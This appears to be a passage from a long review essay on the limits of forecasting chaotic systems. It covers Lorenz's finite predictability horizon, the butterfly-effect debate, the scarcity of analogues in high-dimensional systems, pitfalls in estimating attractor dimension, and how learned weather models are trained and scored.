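Reducing the spacing between measurements from L/8 to L/1,024 means halving it seven times. On a flat map each halving needs four times as many instruments, so all seven need about 16,000 times as many. With a k^(−5/3) spectrum, this extends the forecast by only 0.41 T₀. With k^(−3) it adds seven T₀, and the next seven halvings would add seven more, since each halving adds the same amount, as the horizon formula predicts. In general, a spectrum k^(−p) gives turnover times proportional to ℓ^((3−p)/2), so their sum has a finite limit whenever p is less than 3.

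The figure of 2.7 is rough, because an error might take half a turnover or two turnovers to spread from each scale to the next larger one. The limit would then halve or double, but it would still be finite.

The same sum gives a horizon for each size of eddy. With a k^(−5/3) spectrum, errors from smaller eddies spoil the forecast of an eddy after about 2.7 of its own turnover times. An eddy one-eighth as wide turns over four times as fast, so its horizon is a quarter as long. Large features therefore stay predictable longer than small ones, and a forecast can still place a cyclone correctly days after it can no longer predict the individual showers.

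### A growth rate for each size of error

Growth of this kind calls for an exponent that varies with the size of the error, now known as the finite-size Lyapunov exponent. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Growth of non-infinitesimal perturbations in turbulence*, proposed one for turbulent flows. To find it, one runs many pairs of simulations and records how long an error takes, on average, to grow from δ to rδ, where r is a fixed ratio such as 2. If that average time is τ(δ), the exponent in its usual modern form is

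λ(δ) = ln r / τ(δ)

For very small errors, the finite-size Lyapunov exponent equals the ordinary Lyapunov exponent, and in the three-variable Lorenz system it stays near that value for all but the largest errors.

Turbulence gives a different curve. The turnover time of an eddy is proportional to the square of its wind difference u, and an error of size δ takes about as long to double as eddies with u equal to δ take to turn over. So λ(δ) is proportional to 1/δ², and an error twice as large takes four times as long to double. Adding up these times from the starting error δ to the tolerance Δ gives a horizon proportional to

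Δ² − δ²

Here Δ² − δ² replaces the ln(Δ/δ) of the earlier formula. As the starting error δ shrinks towards zero, the logarithm grows without limit, but Δ² − δ² only approaches Δ². If the tolerance Δ is as large as the strongest winds in the flow, a starting error one-tenth that size already gives 99% of the longest possible forecast.

Both groups tested this with shell models, which keep one variable for each size of eddy and let it interact only with those of similar size. Valadão and colleagues ran their model at two viscosities, one a hundred times lower than the other. Tiny errors grew faster at the lower viscosity, where the smallest eddies are smaller and faster, but larger errors grew at the same rate in both runs, following 1/δ². Aurell and colleagues had seen the same in 1996. They used it to explain why lowering the viscosity hardly changes the forecast horizon for the large eddies,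 even though the ordinary exponent rises without limit, which seems to imply that nearly inviscid fluids are almost impossible to forecast. The horizon hardly changes because the fastest growth ends while the error is still very small.

### The real butterfly effect

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) reviewed the historical evidence in *The real butterfly effect* and concluded that Lorenz used "butterfly effect" to mean this fixed limit, not the sensitivity of systems with few variables. In those systems, a small enough starting error allows a forecast of any length.

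A short equation makes such a limit less strange. In 1926 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson studied how balloons drift apart in turbulent air. The wind differs by an amount proportional to r^(1/3) between two points a distance r apart, so in suitable units the distance between two balloons obeys

dr/dt = r^(1/3)

If they start a distance r₀ apart, the solution is r^(2/3) = r₀^(2/3) + 2t/3, and they are one unit apart after a time 1.5(1 − r₀^(2/3)). This takes 1.485 time units if they start 0.001 apart, and 1.49985 if they start a millionth apart. If they start at the same point, the equation has more than one solution. They may stay together forever, or they may separate and be one unit apart after exactly 1.5 time units, so the law and an exact starting point together do not determine the future. Valadão and colleagues explain that physicists suspect whole flows behave the same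 way, and call this behaviour spontaneous stochasticity.

Real air is not quite like this, because viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. Valadão and colleagues consider turbulence 1 km across with winds of 10 metres per second. Their formulas give a turnover time of 100 seconds for the largest eddies and about 3 milliseconds for the smallest, which are about 0.2 mm across. Errors weaker than the winds in those smallest eddies grow exponentially, so the horizon formula applies to them, and in principle greater precision can always lengthen the forecast. But the error grows by a factor of e roughly every 3 milliseconds, so forecasting 100 seconds further would mean dividing the starting error by a number with more than 13,000 digits. In the shell model of Aurell and colleagues, the exponent was about a hundred times smaller than this estimate assumes, and even then the number would have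 well over 100 digits.

A forecaster would have to know how individual molecules jostle one another long before reaching such precision. Valadão and colleagues tested the effect of this jostling by starting two runs of their shell model from exactly the same state with different random noise. The difference between the runs grew rapidly at first and then followed the same 1/δ² curve. Even a perfect measurement of the wind would therefore not have removed the limit.

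Researchers also disagree about whether a real butterfly can affect distant weather. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* (2024), Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argued that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction dominates at the scale of its wings. Palmer (2024), in a reply, called their model plausible but heuristic, and pointed to work suggesting that even the motions of single molecules may affect large-scale winds in a finite time. Results from the shell model partly support both sides. When Valadão and colleagues disturbed only eddies below the viscous scale, the disturbance first shrank, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, before it grew. With molecular noise in the model, it shrank only to the level of the noise, which then drove the growth. The effect of the flap is probably lost in the molecular noise, but this does not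 lengthen the forecast, because the noise also introduces an error that grows.

Mathematicians have not settled whether the limit follows from the equations of fluid flow. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, says only that a fixed horizon "seems" to exist, and the reply to Pielke and colleagues states that no rigorous proof or disproof of the effect exists. The case for the limit rests on the scaling argument and simulations.

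### Which spectrum the atmosphere has

The atmosphere's energy falls off roughly as k^(−3) for motions wider than about 400 km and as k^(−5/3) for smaller ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) also places the change of slope near 400 km.

The sum can include both slopes of the spectrum. For weather systems 3,200 km across, errors take one T₀ at each of the sizes 3,200, 1,600, 800 and 400 km, for a total of 4 T₀. The sizes below 400 km add (0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) T₀, or about 1.7 T₀. The limit is then about 5.7 T₀, roughly twice what a k^(−5/3) spectrum at all scales would give. It is still finite, since convergence depends on the slope at small scales. Measuring every motion smaller than 400 km could extend the forecast by at most 1.7 T₀.

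Full atmospheric models behave much as this view predicts. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran twin experiments with ICON, a physics-based weather model, and PlaSim, a simpler climate model. Large starting errors grew exponentially for several days at a rate that did not depend on their size. The smallest starting errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so each further reduction in starting error extended the forecast by less than the one before. Small errors do not grow faster than large ones in the three-variable Lorenz equations or in neural networks trained on data without the small scales, which is one reason such networks are a poor guide to the limit. The ICON and PlaSim results also have a weakness, because both models replace individual clouds with approximate formulas.

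Chen and colleagues describe how errors in the atmosphere spread from small scales to large ones. They grow first in convection, where a slight difference in temperature or moisture can decide whether a thunderstorm forms. A misplaced storm releases heat in the wrong place, which pushes air outwards and sends out gravity waves, in which buoyancy pushes displaced air back towards its original level. Once the waves have passed, the Earth's rotation turns part of the disturbance into a lasting circulation in balance with the pressure, and this grows along with the large weather systems.

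### What the 1969 model leaves out

A long-standing objection to Lorenz's model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow, which in theory has a k^(−3) spectrum at these scales, but emphasised results for a k^(−5/3) spectrum. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) raised this objection in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* and generalised the model to address it. Their results support the view that whether the limit is finite depends more on the slope of the spectrum than on the choice of equation.

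In papers published from 2022 to 2024, Shen and colleagues raised a broader objection, which Vonich and Hakim (2026) summarise in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. Shen and colleagues argued that Lorenz's 1969 model illustrates error growth well but is unsuited to estimating how far ahead the real atmosphere can be forecast, because it lacks baroclinic and dissipative processes. Storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles through baroclinic processes, and dissipative processes turn motion into heat. Lorenz acknowledged this gap in 1996.

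The best reply is that these omissions affect the length of the limit more than its existence. Viscosity only cuts the sum short at the smallest eddies. In the example with eddies 1 km across, that happens after about 22 halvings, and the missing terms come to less than a ten-thousandth of the total. Baroclinic processes change how quickly errors grow in the largest weather systems, and so how many days the last steps take, but they don't remove the steps at smaller scales. ICON includes both kinds of process, and its smallest errors still grow fastest. The 1969 model is not a reliable source for the limit in days, however, and estimates from full models mostly put it somewhat beyond two weeks.

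*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) posed a more radical challenge, using the equations of a two-dimensional fluid without viscosity. In these equations, the interaction of many variables can make the large-scale motion easier to predict, the opposite of Lorenz's picture. This is credible for strictly two-dimensional flow, where small whirls tend to merge into large, lasting ones. The atmosphere is closest to two-dimensional at scales above 400 km, where the k^(−3) spectrum already allows long forecasts, and furthest from it among thunderstorms, where errors grow fastest.

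Durran and Gingrich (2014) accept the limit but doubt that small eddies usually spoil forecasts. In a k^(−5/3) flow, an error of a given strength shortens the forecast by about the same amount whatever size of eddy it starts in. If the wind varies by 10 metres per second across the largest eddies, it varies by 1 metre per second across eddies a thousandth as wide. Being 10% wrong about the largest eddies therefore does about as much harm as knowing nothing about the small ones. Durran and Gingrich's version of Lorenz's model matched the error growth in detailed ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, and in both cases the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. For storms like these, a better estimate of the large-scale winds would improve the forecast more than measuring every gust.

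## The view that past records cannot replace the laws when the dimension is high

A forecaster who does not know a system's laws can search past records for a time when the system was in nearly the same state, and predict that it will behave as it did then. Meteorologists call such a past state an analogue. Cecconi and colleagues note that weather forecasters worked in roughly this way until the First World War, comparing the day's map with similar maps they remembered. The method assumes only that fixed rules govern the system and that similar states develop in similar ways, at least for a while.

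The physicist James Clerk Maxwell doubted that this could be of much use in a world where "nothing ever happens twice". An analogue always differs from the present state by some distance ε, which acts like a measurement error at the start of the forecast. In a chaotic system the horizon formula then applies, with ε in place of the starting error. Chaos therefore seems to limit this method as it limits forecasts from equations. Cecconi and colleagues argue that when the dimension is high, the method fails first because the record contains no close analogue, so ε is too large from the start.

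### Lorenz's search for analogues

In 1969 Lorenz searched the weather records for analogues to learn how fast small errors grow in the real atmosphere, rather than to forecast. Two days with nearly the same weather would be a natural twin experiment. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021) describe his data in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*. Each state consisted of the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere, and the record held two states a day for five years, or about 3,650 in all.

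Lorenz reported "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", so he could neither forecast from past records nor directly measure how fast small errors grow. Large differences grow more slowly than small ones, so mediocre pairs understate that rate, and he had to extrapolate. According to the *WISE documentation* (2017) from UCAR, a consortium of American universities that study the atmosphere, he estimated that good analogues would require 140 years of upper-air data.

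A laboratory flow gave the same result. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, a thesis that Lorenz supervised, compared 100 photographs of the moving surface of a fluid. The differences between the closest pairs doubled in 6.6 of the experiment's "days". Extrapolating to small errors shortened the doubling time to 1.7 "days", compared with 2.5 days for the atmosphere by the same method. Rotating the photographs to create extra pairs produced no more good analogues.

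### How long a system takes to return

Good analogues do exist, given enough time. In 1890 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that a system whose motion preserves volume and stays within bounds will return arbitrarily close to almost any state it has been in, infinitely often. The theorem also holds for systems with friction, as long as the starting state is on the attractor. But it does not give the waiting time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the theorem to attack Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases, because it implied that a gas that had spread through a room should eventually return to the corner where it started. Boltzmann replied that nobody could ever wait long enough to see it.

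The Polish mathematician Mark Kac made the reply exact in 1947. Kac's lemma states that the average time between visits to a region is the inverse of the probability of being in it. The lemma holds for ergodic systems, in which a single long trajectory spends a share of its time in each region equal to that region's probability. If that probability is P, a record of M states contains about MP states from the region, or one in every 1/P. A region the system occupies 1% of the time therefore appears about once in every hundred states.

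For an analogue, the region is everything within a distance ε of the present state. On an attractor of size L and dimension D, the system is there for a share of about (ε/L)^D of the time, because it has to match the present state in D independent directions at once, and it does so in each with a chance of about ε/L. The record must therefore hold about

M = (L/ε)^D

states. The table gives this number for matches to within 10% and 5% of the size of the attractor. Its last column turns the formula round, to ε = L/M^(1/D), and gives the closest match to expect among 5,000 independent states.

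| Attractor dimension | States for a 10% match | States for a 5% match | Closest match in 5,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 6% |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million | 24% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 43% |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ | 65% |

Most of the hourly maps in the ERA5 reanalysis nearly repeat the one before, and a winter day is a poor guide to a summer one. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, assume that weather patterns become independent after two days and that a forecaster searches only a four-month season. That leaves 60 candidates a year, or about 5,000 since 1940.

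Storing the states more often helps only a little in high dimensions. If the record is continuous, the trajectory can pass near the present state at any moment, not just at a moment of measurement. Popovich notes that this reduces the exponent from D to D − 1. The reduction helps a lot in two or three dimensions, but not enough in ten.

Physicists who use the formula put the limit at about the same dimension. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, consider it practically impossible to find even a 5% match when D is 6 or 7, and Baldovin and colleagues call the necessary records prohibitive when D is above about 5 to 7. These limits are based on average waiting times, but the waiting time varies greatly from state to state. Platzer and colleagues credit Catherine Nicolis with showing this in 1998. Rare states need the longest records, so the method works worst for unusual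 weather, when forecasts matter most.

In high dimension, the nearest analogue is also only slightly closer than the next ones. According to Platzer and colleagues, the distance to the k-th closest state grows as k^(1/D), where D is the dimension. The thirtieth-closest state is about 5.5 times as far away as the closest in two dimensions, but only about 1.25 times as far in fifteen. A forecaster in fifteen dimensions can therefore average many analogues to reduce the effect of noise, because the others match the current state almost as well as the nearest one does.

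### The same obstacle without chaos

The Lyapunov exponent does not appear in this derivation. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of finding analogues does not depend on chaos and would be just as great in a regular system. Their example is a chain of n harmonic oscillators, such as weights joined by springs, whose frequencies have no common multiple. The motion is not chaotic, but the waiting time still grows as (L/ε)^n.

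Suppose ten metronomes each swing about once a second, and no two periods have a simple ratio. A forecaster using past records needs a past moment when every metronome was at the same point in its swing as now, to within a window of one-twentieth of a cycle. Each has a one in 20 chance of that, so all ten agree about once in 20¹⁰ seconds, or 325,000 years. A forecaster who instead timed each metronome separately for an hour could forecast all ten for several hours, because the timing errors grow only in proportion to time.

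So a system can be easy to forecast from its laws and impossible to forecast from analogues. Conversely, the three-variable Lorenz system is chaotic, but its dimension is about 2.06, so a fairly short record contains good analogues.

### Twenty variables and twenty-one

Cecconi and colleagues tested the formula on the one-scale ring model, with a constant force of 5. For each of 1,000 reference states, they counted how many states in records of up to ten million lay within a distance ε. The attractor dimension is 6.6 with 20 variables and 3.1 with 21 (explained in the first section). With 21 variables they found close matches easily, some within a ten-thousandth of the largest distance between any two states. With 20 variables, even the record of ten million states contained no match much closer than a hundredth of that distance.

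They report that a match within 1% takes a record of about 100 states with 21 variables and more than ten million with 20. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, read the second figure from the same results as at least a billion. The formula as it stands gives neither number. With L/ε = 100, it gives 100^3.1, or 1.6 million states, for the 21-variable ring and 100^6.6, or 16 trillion, for the 20-variable one, both more than ten thousand times too large.

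The ratio between them is right, however. A billion is ten million times a hundred, and 100^(6.6 − 3.1) is also ten million. The formula is really a proportionality,

M = K (L/ε)^D

and in this experiment the constant K is a little under 1/10,000 for both rings. The number of matches that Cecconi and colleagues found confirms this. Comparing 1,000 reference states with ten million others gives ten billion pairs. Without the constant, the chance that any of them lay within 1% of each other in the 20-variable ring would be less than one in a thousand. With it there should be about ten such pairs, which fits their finding that matches ran out at around that distance.

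The constant is so small because the power law holds only at distances far below the size of the attractor. Setting K = 1 amounts to assuming that it holds all the way up to that size. The figure of 100 states means that the chance of a match is 1 in 100 at a distance of 1%, and the chance must reach 1 at a distance of 100%. Over this range it therefore grows, on average, in proportion to the distance, as it would if the attractor were a line. The trajectory of the 21-variable ring probably keeps going round nearly the same loop, so that the separate laps and the three dimensions show up only at smaller distances. For the 20-variable ring, the same reasoning gives an average exponent of 4.5 instead of 6.6.

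The constant K differs between systems. For one state on the attractor of the Lorenz equations, Platzer and colleagues found a scale that almost equals the largest distance between two states, so K is close to 1 there. The formula is therefore unreliable for the total number of states needed, but it predicts well how that number grows as the match gets closer. A match ten times closer takes 1,300 times as many states when D is 3.1 and four million times as many when D is 6.6. A favourable constant also helps less as the dimension rises. Making the record 10,000 times longer brings the nearest analogue 2.5 times closer in ten dimensions and only 1.6 times closer in twenty.

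### What this means for the atmosphere

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated that one would have to wait about 10³⁰ years for two weather patterns over an area such as the Northern Hemisphere to agree within the error of observation. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. The American government's climate website quotes his figure in *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*.

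Platzer and colleagues set out the reasoning. Let a be the chance that two unrelated states agree closely enough in one independent direction. The chance that they agree in all D directions is a^D, and the chance that none of M past states matches the current one in all D directions is (1 − a^D)^M. For this to fall to 5%, M must be about 3/a^D. If a is one in ten and D is 31, the forecaster needs 3 × 10³¹ states, which would take 5 × 10²⁹ years to collect at 60 independent states a year.

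Lorenz's estimate of 140 years and van den Dool's of 10³⁰ years differ so much because they refer to matches of different quality. The formula implies that in 28 dimensions, a match ten times closer requires a record 10²⁸ times longer. Neither figure is much use as a number of years, but van den Dool's does show that no archive will ever supply a hemispheric analogue as close to the current state as a measurement.

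Estimates of the atmosphere's dimension also differ. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani think it is most likely between 1,000 and 10,000, whereas Platzer and Chapron cite a range of 10 to 20. The lower range covers only the large-scale circulation, which leaves out most of the atmosphere's motions. Analogue forecasting is likely to work poorly with either estimate. With 5,000 independent states and a dimension of 10, a forecast from the closest match starts with an error of around 43% of the attractor's size.

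The gain from a longer record, worked out earlier for the Lorenz equations, is much smaller here. Putting M = (L/ε)^D into the horizon formula gives

T = (1/λ) [ln(Δ/L) + (ln M)/D]

Doubling M adds (ln 2)/(λD) to the forecast, the time an error takes to double divided by the dimension. If errors double in 2.5 days, a record twice as long extends an analogue forecast by six hours in ten dimensions and by three hours in twenty. ERA5 starts in 1940, so its record won't double in length until well into the next century. The horizon formula strictly applies only to small errors, so these hours are rough, but a more careful treatment would still divide the gain by D.

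Platzer and colleagues compared forecasts made from past records in two versions of the ring model, at settings where 12 variables have a dimension of about 8 and 20 variables a dimension of about 12. To make the records equally dense, they used 1,000 time units for the smaller system and 100,000 for the larger. At five days per time unit, that is 14 years and nearly 1,400 years. The forecasts were then about equally good, with errors of 15 to 40% of the typical distance between two random states, so a hundred times more data only made up for four extra dimensions.

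Forecasters who want to use analogues therefore reduce the dimension first. In another study, van den Dool did so by matching the weather only within a 900 km circle. A 15-year record then usually contained several good analogues. Forecasts made from these analogues for 12 hours ahead were more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, and the spread among them was a good guide to their accuracy. However, a small circle limits how far ahead the method can forecast, because weather from outside soon moves in.

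Matching only a few quantities has a similar drawback, because matches become easier to find but less informative. The climate website's article on forecasting El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, describes six past cases chosen for their likeness to the current one. What followed differed widely among the six. The article attributes this to the small pool of candidates and to selection criteria that always leave out something relevant. Popovich mentions a method that replaces the model with analogues in data assimilation. Even there, where frequent observations correct the forecasts, the search for analogues gets much worse above about 20 dimensions.

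### Measuring the dimension from a record

Before relying on analogues, a forecaster would like to know the dimension, which is usually estimated with the correlation sum that Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced in 1983. The correlation sum C(ε) is the share of all pairs of states that are closer together than a distance ε. At small distances it shrinks as ε^D, where D is the dimension, so a plot of log C against log ε is a straight line of slope D. If the record contains only one quantity, the states are the lists of past values used in delay embedding, and the forecaster lengthens these lists until the slope stops rising. Random noise has no attractor, so its slope should keep rising as the lists get longer.

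Fraedrich (2007) describes the close connection between estimating dimension and forecasting. The distances between a state and its nearest neighbours give the dimension, and the rate at which the neighbours spread apart shows how quickly a forecast loses its value. Both calculations depend on close pairs of states, so a record too short for analogues is also too short to show reliably that analogues would work.

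Leonard Smith proposed that a reliable estimate needs about 42^D states, where D is the dimension, so that the straight part of the plot covers a factor of about 30 in distance. That is 1,764 states for a dimension of 2 and about 74,000 for 3, but about 131 million for 5 and 5.5 billion for 6. Cecconi and colleagues consider the amounts for 5 and 6 out of reach for ordinary experiments.

Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle gave a much weaker condition in 1992, which no estimate should violate. A record of N states contains about N²/2 pairs. To see a slope over even a factor of ten in distance, at least one pair must be closer than a tenth of the attractor's size, and the expected number of such pairs is (N²/2) × 10^(−D). Setting this to at least 1 gives, after dropping a small constant,

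D ≤ 2 log₁₀ N

A record of 1,000 states cannot support a dimension estimate above 6, and a record of 10,000 cannot support one above 8. There are about 31,000 daily weather maps since 1940, so their limit is 9. A dimension of 10 to 20 for the large-scale circulation is above that limit, and a record of this length could support it only over a narrow range of distances. That figure is best taken as a rough measure of how the maps are spread out at the distances that separate them.

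For a dimension of 6, the ceiling allows an estimate from 1,000 states, while Smith's rule requires 5.5 billion. An estimate above the ceiling is certainly wrong, but one below it may be wrong too.

### The climate attractor

In 1984 Catherine and Grégoire Nicolis applied the method to the climate of the past million years. They used a series of oxygen isotopes from a deep-sea core, which reflects the growth and melting of the ice sheets, and found a dimension of about 3.1. If this was right, a few variables governed the ice ages, and the task was to find the few equations that linked them. Other researchers soon reported low-dimensional attractors for the weather, some from records of a single quantity at a single place.

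Grassberger reanalysed the core in 1986 and found no sign of a low-dimensional attractor. The core had yielded only 184 measurements, which were interpolated to give 500 points. Interpolated points lie on a smooth curve between their neighbours, so they add pairs that are close together only because they are close in time, and these pairs lower the estimated dimension. The claimed dimension was well below the ceiling of 5.4 that Eckmann and Ruelle's condition sets for 500 points, so that condition alone would not have exposed the mistake. Smith's rule would have required more than 100,000 points. Baldovin and colleagues recall that many researchers in the 1980s overlooked the limits of short records and that misleading papers appeared even in important journals.

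Lorenz suggested a more charitable explanation in 1991. If a quantity belongs to a part of the system that is only loosely connected to the rest, a dimension estimated from a short record of it may mainly reflect the dimension of that part. Such an estimate has some meaning, but it does not describe the whole atmosphere.

Noise can also look like a simple attractor. Popovich generated noise in which slow fluctuations are much stronger than fast ones, as in many natural records, and obtained a dimension of about 1.4 although no rule linked one value to the next. Pure white noise gave about 8 for records of 1,000 to 16,000 values. That estimate is impossible for 1,000 values, where the ceiling is 6, but it is below the ceiling of 8.4 for 16,000 values. It also hardly changed as the record grew, which many people would take as a sign that it was real. It came from the settings of the calculation,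 which used lists of 16 values throughout.

The surrogate-data test, which James Theiler and colleagues introduced in 1992, guards against this by comparing a series with scrambled copies of itself. The laser series passed this same test, while the sunspot series failed it, though researchers had once claimed a low-dimensional attractor for sunspots too. To make each copy, one splits the series into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. Popovich accepted a series only if forecasts of the copies had errors more than twice as large as forecasts of the original. The copies' errors were 17 times as large for the Lorenz equations but about equal to the original's for both kinds of noise, so the dimensions estimated for the noise are meaningless.

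Passing the test shows that the past of the series holds some information of the kind that analogues use, but it does not prove that the dimension is low enough for good analogues. The ceiling and Smith's rule still apply to the estimated dimension.

### Tides, and systems with few effective dimensions

Cecconi and colleagues regard the tides as one of the few important cases in which people forecast successfully from past records. Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked out the equations, but nobody managed to solve them for a real harbour, because that requires the exact shape of the coast and sea floor. Yet by the early nineteenth century people had good methods for making tide tables wherever somebody had kept a record. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin later showed that a sum of 10 or 20 regular waves reproduces the water level well, and machines made of gears and pulleys added up these waves until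 digital computers replaced them.

A full description of the water in a harbour would include every small eddy, so its dimension must be enormous, but the eddies hardly affect the water level. Studies that applied delay embedding to tidal records found effective dimensions of only 3 to 4, and errors that grew by a factor of e in about five hours. This growth is slow enough to allow forecasts a few hours ahead, and with so few dimensions, a modest record contains close analogues of the current state.

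The tides are weaker evidence for forecasting without laws than they seem. Kelvin's method takes the frequencies of the waves from astronomy and uses the record only to find the height and timing of each wave at a given harbour, rather than to search for analogues. Twenty waves have 40 such numbers to estimate, and one year of hourly readings supplies 8,760 values. This is why a tide table can cover a year, far beyond the few hours that analogues would allow. As with the metronomes, a little knowledge of the structure removed the need to wait impossibly long for a close analogue.

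The two-scale ring with five slow variables is a clearer example. Its dimension is about 10, but its effective dimension is only 3 at distances larger than the fast variables' share of the motion. If the fast variables are 20 times smaller than the slow ones, the change occurs at about a twentieth of the attractor's size. Above this distance, halving ε requires a record about nine times as long, and below it, one nearly 900 times as long.

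Cecconi and colleagues point out that a forecaster interested only in the slow variables can stop at the change and use what Lorenz would have called mediocre analogues. These match in the slow variables but differ in the fast ones. The difference matters little because errors of that size grow about ten times more slowly than the smallest errors. A record of only the slow variables would serve almost as well. If the record also included the fast variables, as finer records do, the forecaster would be tempted to search in ten dimensions for a match that forecasting the slow variables does not require.

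Modelling only the slow motions works if they are few and much slower than the rest. The atmosphere has no such gap between slow and fast motions, so there is no obvious cutoff for which ones to include. Its large-scale circulation alone exceeds the 5 to 7 dimensions at which analogues become impractical.

Even where the large scales have a low dimension, the small scales affect forecasts made from past records. Platzer and Chapron added random disturbances to the three-variable Lorenz equations to represent motions too small to observe, and forecast the three variables from 50 analogues at a time. They converted the model's time into atmospheric time and its records into years of weather maps. For a forecast one day ahead, about 20 years of maps were enough for the average of the analogues to agree with the true average outcome. Getting the spread of outcomes right as well took about a century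 of maps, because the analogues' distance from the present state added to the spread that the small motions caused. Longer forecasts needed less data. After a few days, the small motions had spread the outcomes so widely that it no longer mattered much how closely the analogues matched the present state, and more records could not have narrowed the spread.

### The argument against forecasting from data alone

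In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, wrote that the flood of data had made the scientific method obsolete. Hosni and Vulpiani replied with the recurrence argument. They assumed the best case for forecasting from data, with fixed rules, complete states and exact measurements. Even then, the length of the record needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and above a moderate dimension nobody will ever have a long enough record. They concluded that if forecasting from data alone fails under these conditions, it can hardly succeed in messier fields, such as predicting crime.

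The mathematics is sound, and no increase in computing power or storage removes the difficulty. In ten dimensions, a record a thousand times longer only halves the distance to the nearest analogue. The argument is weaker when it extends from analogues to data in general. Hosni and Vulpiani state that without a theory, a purely inductive method can work only from time series and analogues. Cecconi and colleagues argue more carefully that the difficulty affects every method that has to collect enough recurrences, and any analysis of a time series "without any guess on the underlying dynamics".

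They support this with a proof by Toby Cubitt and colleagues that finding a system's equations from data is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But the proof concerns the worst case, and a particular system may be much easier. The joint state of the metronomes, for example, practically never recurs, but each metronome repeats its own motion every second, so a forecaster who guesses that they move independently needs only an hour of data.

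The argument therefore applies only to methods that need whole states to recur, such as searching for analogues and estimating a dimension. It may not apply to a trained network, if the network can learn a rule from parts of the state that recur often.

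## The view that a trained model does not need the past to repeat

Anderson (2008), in *The End of Theory*, told scientists they could stop looking for models and let computers find the patterns in their data. His main example was Google, which ranked web pages by the links pointing to them, without a theory of why one page was better than another. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote. His best scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter's sequencing of DNA from the sea and the air, which had revealed thousands of unknown species, although nobody knew what they looked like or how they lived.

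Neither example involves forecasting a system that changes, and critics found the general claim easy to attack. Hosni and Vulpiani (2018), in *Data science and the art of modelling*, noted a 99.26% correlation between divorces in Maine and American margarine consumption from 2000 to 2009. They also argued that no data are truly raw, since someone has to decide what to record and how often. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani illustrate the point with BACON, an AI program from the 1980s that rediscovered Kepler's third law from a table of the planets' distances and periods. Kepler himself had only a list of positions in the sky and had to work out which quantities were worth calculating.

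Meteorologists settled long ago which quantities to record, so this objection matters less to them. Their field also provides a much stronger case for data than Anderson's. Since 2022, researchers have trained neural networks on about 40 years of reanalysis, and these networks now match or beat the best physics-based models on most common scores. Forty years is a tiny fraction of the record needed to search for analogues.

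### How a learned model works

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the usual form of a learned weather model's step as

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt))

Here x is the global state, Δt is a fixed step, usually 6 to 24 hours, and f is a neural network that calculates the change. Some models use only the present state, and others also use the previous one.

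The network contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In training, a computer takes a state from the reanalysis, such as noon on some day in 1994, and runs the network one step. It compares the result with the reanalysis for 6 p.m. that day and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times with other pairs of states from the record, without using any equations of motion.

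The computer feeds each of the network's outputs back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps. Errors feed back too, so developers often finish the training by running several steps in a row and penalising the error in all of them. Training takes a lot of computation, but running a trained network takes little. Chen and colleagues put its speed at 10,000 to 100,000 times that of a modern physics-based model.

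The choice of error measure has a large effect on the forecasts. Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit either town A or town B, with equal chances. A forecast that puts the storm at A has no error half the time and a total squared error of 2 the other half, because it is wrong at both towns when the storm hits B. Its average is therefore 1. A forecast of half a storm at each town always has a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Training on squared error therefore produces forecasts that become too smooth as the lead time grows.

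Newer models avoid this by producing ensembles and training on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) or a similar measure. The CRPS is the average distance between the ensemble members and the real outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members, so lower is better. In the example, an ensemble with half its members at A and half at B scores 0.25 at each town, while the half-strength storm scores 0.5. Sharp forecasts that differ from one another therefore score better. ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, creates these differences by adding random noise inside the network. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts each 12-hour step with pure noise and refines it over several passes into a weather map that fits the two preceding states.

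### How the models score

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives the results that made these models famous. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a lead time. Huawei's Pangu-Weather appeared the same year. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, its version with 24-hour steps keeps the anomaly correlation for the height of a mid-level pressure surface above 0.6 for 9.3 days. GenCast, published in 2025, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

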